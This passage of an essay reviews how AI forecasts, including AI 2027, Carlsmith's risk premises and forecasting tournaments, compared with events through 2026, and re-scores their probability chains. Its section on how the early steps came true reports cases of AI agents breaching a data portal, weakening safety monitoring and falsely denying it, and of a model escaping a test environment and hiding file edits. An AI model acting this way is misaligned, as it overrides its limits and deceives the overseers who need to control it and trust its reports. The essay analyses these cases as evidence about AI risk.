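Later data raised the estimated pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo put it at about 75% in a note added in July 2026, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70 to 90% in August.

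### Outside gradings

People who grade their own story decide which sentences count as predictions and how closely events must match them. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), by someone with no connection to AI 2027's authors, lists 53 predictions and rates 27 of them as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Four are behind, 13 are "emerging", and nine are not yet testable. Excluding those nine, the success rate is 61% if the emerging predictions count as failures and 87% if they are also excluded. The tracker uses the authors' own grading as one of its reference points, so it is not a fully independent check.

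It finds that dangers have arrived before the abilities that were supposed to produce them. In the story, an AI system becomes expert at hacking in early 2027. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws. Coding scores were behind the story's schedule at the time.

FutureSearch contributed a more cautious forecast to the original project. In its *AI 2027 Update* (2026), one forecaster calls the resemblance between the story and events unnerving, but moves the expected date of a superhuman coder only from 2032 to 2031. Some of the resemblances are loose. In the story, people who sympathise with AI safety lose influence or their jobs in 2027. FutureSearch compares this with the American government's decision in February 2026 to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused some of the Pentagon's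 terms. A long story offers many chances for such matches, and nobody has worked out how many to expect by luck. FutureSearch also notes that China plays a major part in the story but had done little of note by April 2026.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) looked at a narrower set of claims and found that the predictions for August 2025 came true in September. Outsiders therefore broadly agree with the authors that events have followed the story's direction, but somewhat more slowly.

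### A faster speed-up than the authors expected

The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmarks and data centres. The story depends far more on how much AI speeds up AI research, for which the authors had given a pace of only 17%. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the figure was low mainly because they now thought AI had helped less in early 2025 than they had assumed. The speed-up had grown about as fast as they expected, but from a lower starting point.

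By November the same link looked very different. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast (2 to the power of 0.8), which put this part of the story five months ahead of schedule. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup from 1.3 to 3 times, and the same calculation gives a range of 1.2 to 2.4 times for the speedup due to AI.

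The forecasters had not expected this. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November below 4%. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all office work will arrive before 2028.

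The dates in chained forecasts have moved a great deal in both directions. They moved later during 2025. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reported that Kokotajlo's median for AI that automates coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. Since his median moved by two years in about eight months, it could easily move again.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecast dates should move earlier but puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He worries that some people now expect superintelligence in 2027, and says that many are making changes they should have made months ago.

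### The forecasts people remember

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster owes much to *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo and colleagues credit it with anticipating models that reason in written steps, American limits on chip exports and $100 million training runs, while admitting that it got many things wrong. Scott Alexander calls it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years in his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027*, though he is not a neutral judge, since he co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo has since said that AI propaganda proved less effective than he feared in 2021.

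The 2021 scenario, written before ChatGPT, is a harder test of forecasting than a prediction made in April 2025 about the rest of that year. But it is famous because it did well, and people seldom reread the forecasts that failed. *2025 in AI predictions* lists some of those, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025.

A list of forecasts that is fixed in advance and graded in full avoids this problem. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) covers every forecast the annual report made from 2018 to 2025. Of 69 predictions, 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong, a 48% success rate if the partly right ones count as misses. A story that needed five independent predictions to be right, each with that chance of success, would come true 2.5% of the time.

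Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027, has a more mixed record than *AI 2027*. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) grades three of the essay's major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one, that freely available models would fade, as clearly wrong. A few years before the essay, Aschenbrenner reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave its first premise a 25% chance by 2070.

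### Who underestimated AI

Tournaments also have a fixed list of questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about four AI achievements that have since happened. The institute's paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
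|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so their mistake about AI wasn't part of a general doubt about new technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions with known answers, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a formula that extended the current trend.

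*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes similar results from contests that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters underestimated benchmark scores by the widest margin, and they still did so in the second year, when machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved.

Todd (2026), a writer on AI and careers, finds the same order over the 18 months to October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public were furthest behind, experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who allowed six to 18 months for events that company leaders predicted within six would have done well. Todd also underestimated progress himself. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems,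 by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or helping to, by 2040. One enthusiast gave an OpenAI model a 60% chance of solving one in 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the flow of fluids. The announcement came about nine months after the enthusiast's deadline and about 28 years before the researchers' median date.

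Some groups did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 forecasters, most of them early in their careers and worried about AI. Their median forecast was almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks, somewhat too high on one and too low on two. They expected the combined annualised revenue of three leading companies to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

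Survey respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected them later. In the tournament, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of existential risk. The superforecasters' poor record on AI progress therefore supports only limited conclusions. The panel that judged Carlsmith's argument reached its low overall probability mostly because it doubted the later steps, and wrong forecasts about mathematics benchmarks are not much evidence against those doubts.

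### The ten-step case

The checklist that gave transformative AGI a 0.4% chance by 2043 has 17 years left, and none of its ten steps is settled. The early signs mostly favour higher figures. The checklist gave a 60% chance to inventing the necessary algorithms and 46% to a huge increase in chips and power. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, from November 2026, the economist Jason Furman writes that data centre construction is on course to be one of the largest peacetime investment booms in American history. If both steps were certain, the total would rise only to 1.4%. If the step on running costs, which had a 16% chance, were also certain, the total would be 9%.

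So good news about algorithms and chips barely changes the total unless the other figures change too, as they probably should, because cheaper AI is more likely if AI helps to design better AI. Ted Sanders had argued that automated research would help but would soon run short of computing power. METR's estimate that the pace of progress has doubled is consistent with the first half of that argument. There is no sign of the shortage in that estimate yet, although one could still appear as the speed-up grows.

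The derailments the checklist considers also look more likely than they did. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments imposed a long enough pause, the sixth step would fail, and the checklist's low overall probability would prove right for a reason that has little to do with how hard AGI is to build.

### Prosperity so far

The hopeful essays by Altman and Amodei share five steps: capable AI, faster research, wide use, much faster growth and shared gains. AI's capabilities have improved quickly, and there is strong evidence of faster research in mathematics, where AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026. That evidence doesn't test Amodei's main claim, which is about biology, because biologists, unlike mathematicians, have to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover.

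AI use and revenue have also grown faster than expected. Todd reports that people used AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, against a typical forecast of 4%. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

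The evidence becomes weak at the fourth step. Furman estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. Most of the money is spent on imports, which add nothing to American output. He calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

In Altman and Amodei's chain, growth comes from people and firms producing more because they have AI, a step that Furman finds hard to see. The 0.3% is not an early part of that growth, because building a data centre adds to GDP in the year of construction whether or not anyone finds a good use for it.

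His judgement doesn't yet settle the argument between economists either. If the gains came evenly, productivity would rise by about 1.4% over two years under Aghion and Bunel's estimate and by about 0.1% under Acemoglu's. Ordinary swings in productivity could hide even the larger gain for a while, and gains from a new technology seldom come evenly. Most forecasters, including Todd, had also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The absence of a large effect so far counts only slightly against the optimists, because they expected it later.

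Citrini Research's story of an economic crisis by June 2028 also lacks evidence, because it depends on large job losses that have not happened. The step in which most people share in the gains could not have happened yet, because there have been no large gains.

### Re-scoring a chain

When the early steps of a chain come true, the simplest way to update its probability is to divide by the probability those steps had at the start:

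P(chain, once the early steps have happened) = P(chain) ÷ P(early steps)

Carlsmith's first two premises are that advanced planning systems become feasible and that there are strong incentives to build them. He gave them a combined chance of 52%. AI systems now outperform the best people at some kinds of mathematics and find security flaws on a scale no human team has matched, and companies compete to sell agents that plan and act. One can still dispute whether these systems are as strategically aware as his definition requires. If we treat both premises as certain and keep his other estimates unchanged, his overall estimate rises from 5.1% to 9.9%.

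| Chain | Original probability | Steps set to certain | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's premises | 5.1% | First two | 9.9% |
| The same premises, superforecasters' medians | 0.2% | First two | 0.3% |
| Ten-step checklist | 0.4% | First one | 0.7% |
| Five-step prosperity chain at 80% a step | 33% | First one | 41% |

The increase depends on how much each forecaster doubted the first two premises. The superforecasters had already given them a combined 72% chance, so their total rises by less than half, while Carlsmith's nearly doubles. No total can rise above the product of the probabilities of the remaining steps.

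Doom and prosperity can both become more likely in this table because futures in which AI disappoints become less likely. Someone who cites recent progress as a reason to raise the probability of only one of these endings also needs evidence about the later steps.

### How the early steps came true

Dividing this way uses only the fact that a step happened. How it happened is also evidence, some of it for Carlsmith's later premises and some against them.

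Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, and that most of the cases were from May or June. Information Age reported that in one case an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. ABC News reported that in two others, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. Researchers at Anthropic told a model, Mythos Preview, to try to escape from a restricted test environment. It escaped and then emailed one of the researchers. In a separate test, the model edited files it wasn't supposed to touch and hid the changes from the record.

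These cases support Carlsmith's third premise, that building aligned systems is much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. They involve leading companies that were trying to avoid such behaviour. They also show that warnings can be slow to arrive, since the Australian government didn't learn of the June breach until September.

However, Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the breach minor, and none of these cases comes near the trillion dollars of damage in the fourth premise. People noticed the behaviour, published it and sometimes acted on it. Anthropic at first limited Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations. Carlsmith expected small accidents to give warning, and many such warnings may leave the world better prepared for a large accident. But the public record can't show how many cases went unnoticed.

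Some invented figures show how much these readings matter. Suppose a run of incidents like this had an 80% chance of happening if the third premise is true and a 50% chance if it is false. Carlsmith's 40% estimate for that premise would then rise to 52%. He also gave 40% to his fifth premise, that the damage grows until people lose control. That estimate might fall to 30% if the warnings lead to better defences, or rise to 60% if AI improves too quickly for anyone to learn from them.

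| Reading of 2026, with the first two premises certain | Third premise | Fifth premise | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change to later premises | 40% | 40% | 9.9% |
| Alignment looks harder | 52% | 40% | 13% |
| Defences improve | 40% | 30% | 7% |
| Both | 52% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment looks harder and progress is too fast to respond | 52% | 60% | 19% |

The optimists' estimates for the prosperity chain also need revising. The incidents should lower their estimates for wide use and fast growth, because AI that companies can't trust to work unsupervised will add less to output. Faster progress in research should raise them.

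### Stories with the same beginning

The newsletter Second Thoughts argues that people who expect an explosion in AI progress and people who expect a slower, more complicated path make similar predictions for the period before AI is about as capable as people. Lifland thinks some evidence will separate the two views before then, but worries that people will miss it. A reader of the newsletter described *AI 2027* as two stories, one in which life goes on much as normal until early 2027 and one in which AI suddenly takes over most office work, and pointed out that the first doesn't imply the second.

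How much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind depends on how much more likely it is under one view than under another. Suppose someone gives the takeoff story a 20% chance, and the events of 2025 had a 60% chance if the story is right and a 40% chance if it is wrong. Those events raise the story's probability only to 27%. The acceleration that METR reported should count for more, even though the takeoff forecast put its chance at only about 4%. If a sceptic would have given it 1%, the story's probability rises from 27% to 60%. METR's figure is partly a guess, so the real update should be smaller.

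A forecast can also get most of its inputs right and still be wrong. A commenter on the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes Alexander's review of Ajeya Cotra's earlier model of when AI would arrive. Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become, but assumed that better algorithms would bring gains of 30% a year when they actually brought about 200%. Over five years, the first rate compounds to a factor of 3.7 and the second to 243, and that one mistake was enough to throw off the whole estimate. Another commenter points out that a claim that a model is aligned, unlike a coding score, can't be graded, at least until something goes badly wrong.

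Some of the remaining forecasts can be checked soon. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a sceptic's reply to the story, predicts that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027, which contradicts the November forecasts. The next large batch of questions from the existential risk tournament, on subjects such as AGI and employment, resolves in 2030. Carlsmith's deadline is 2070, and his last two premises could stay untested until then.
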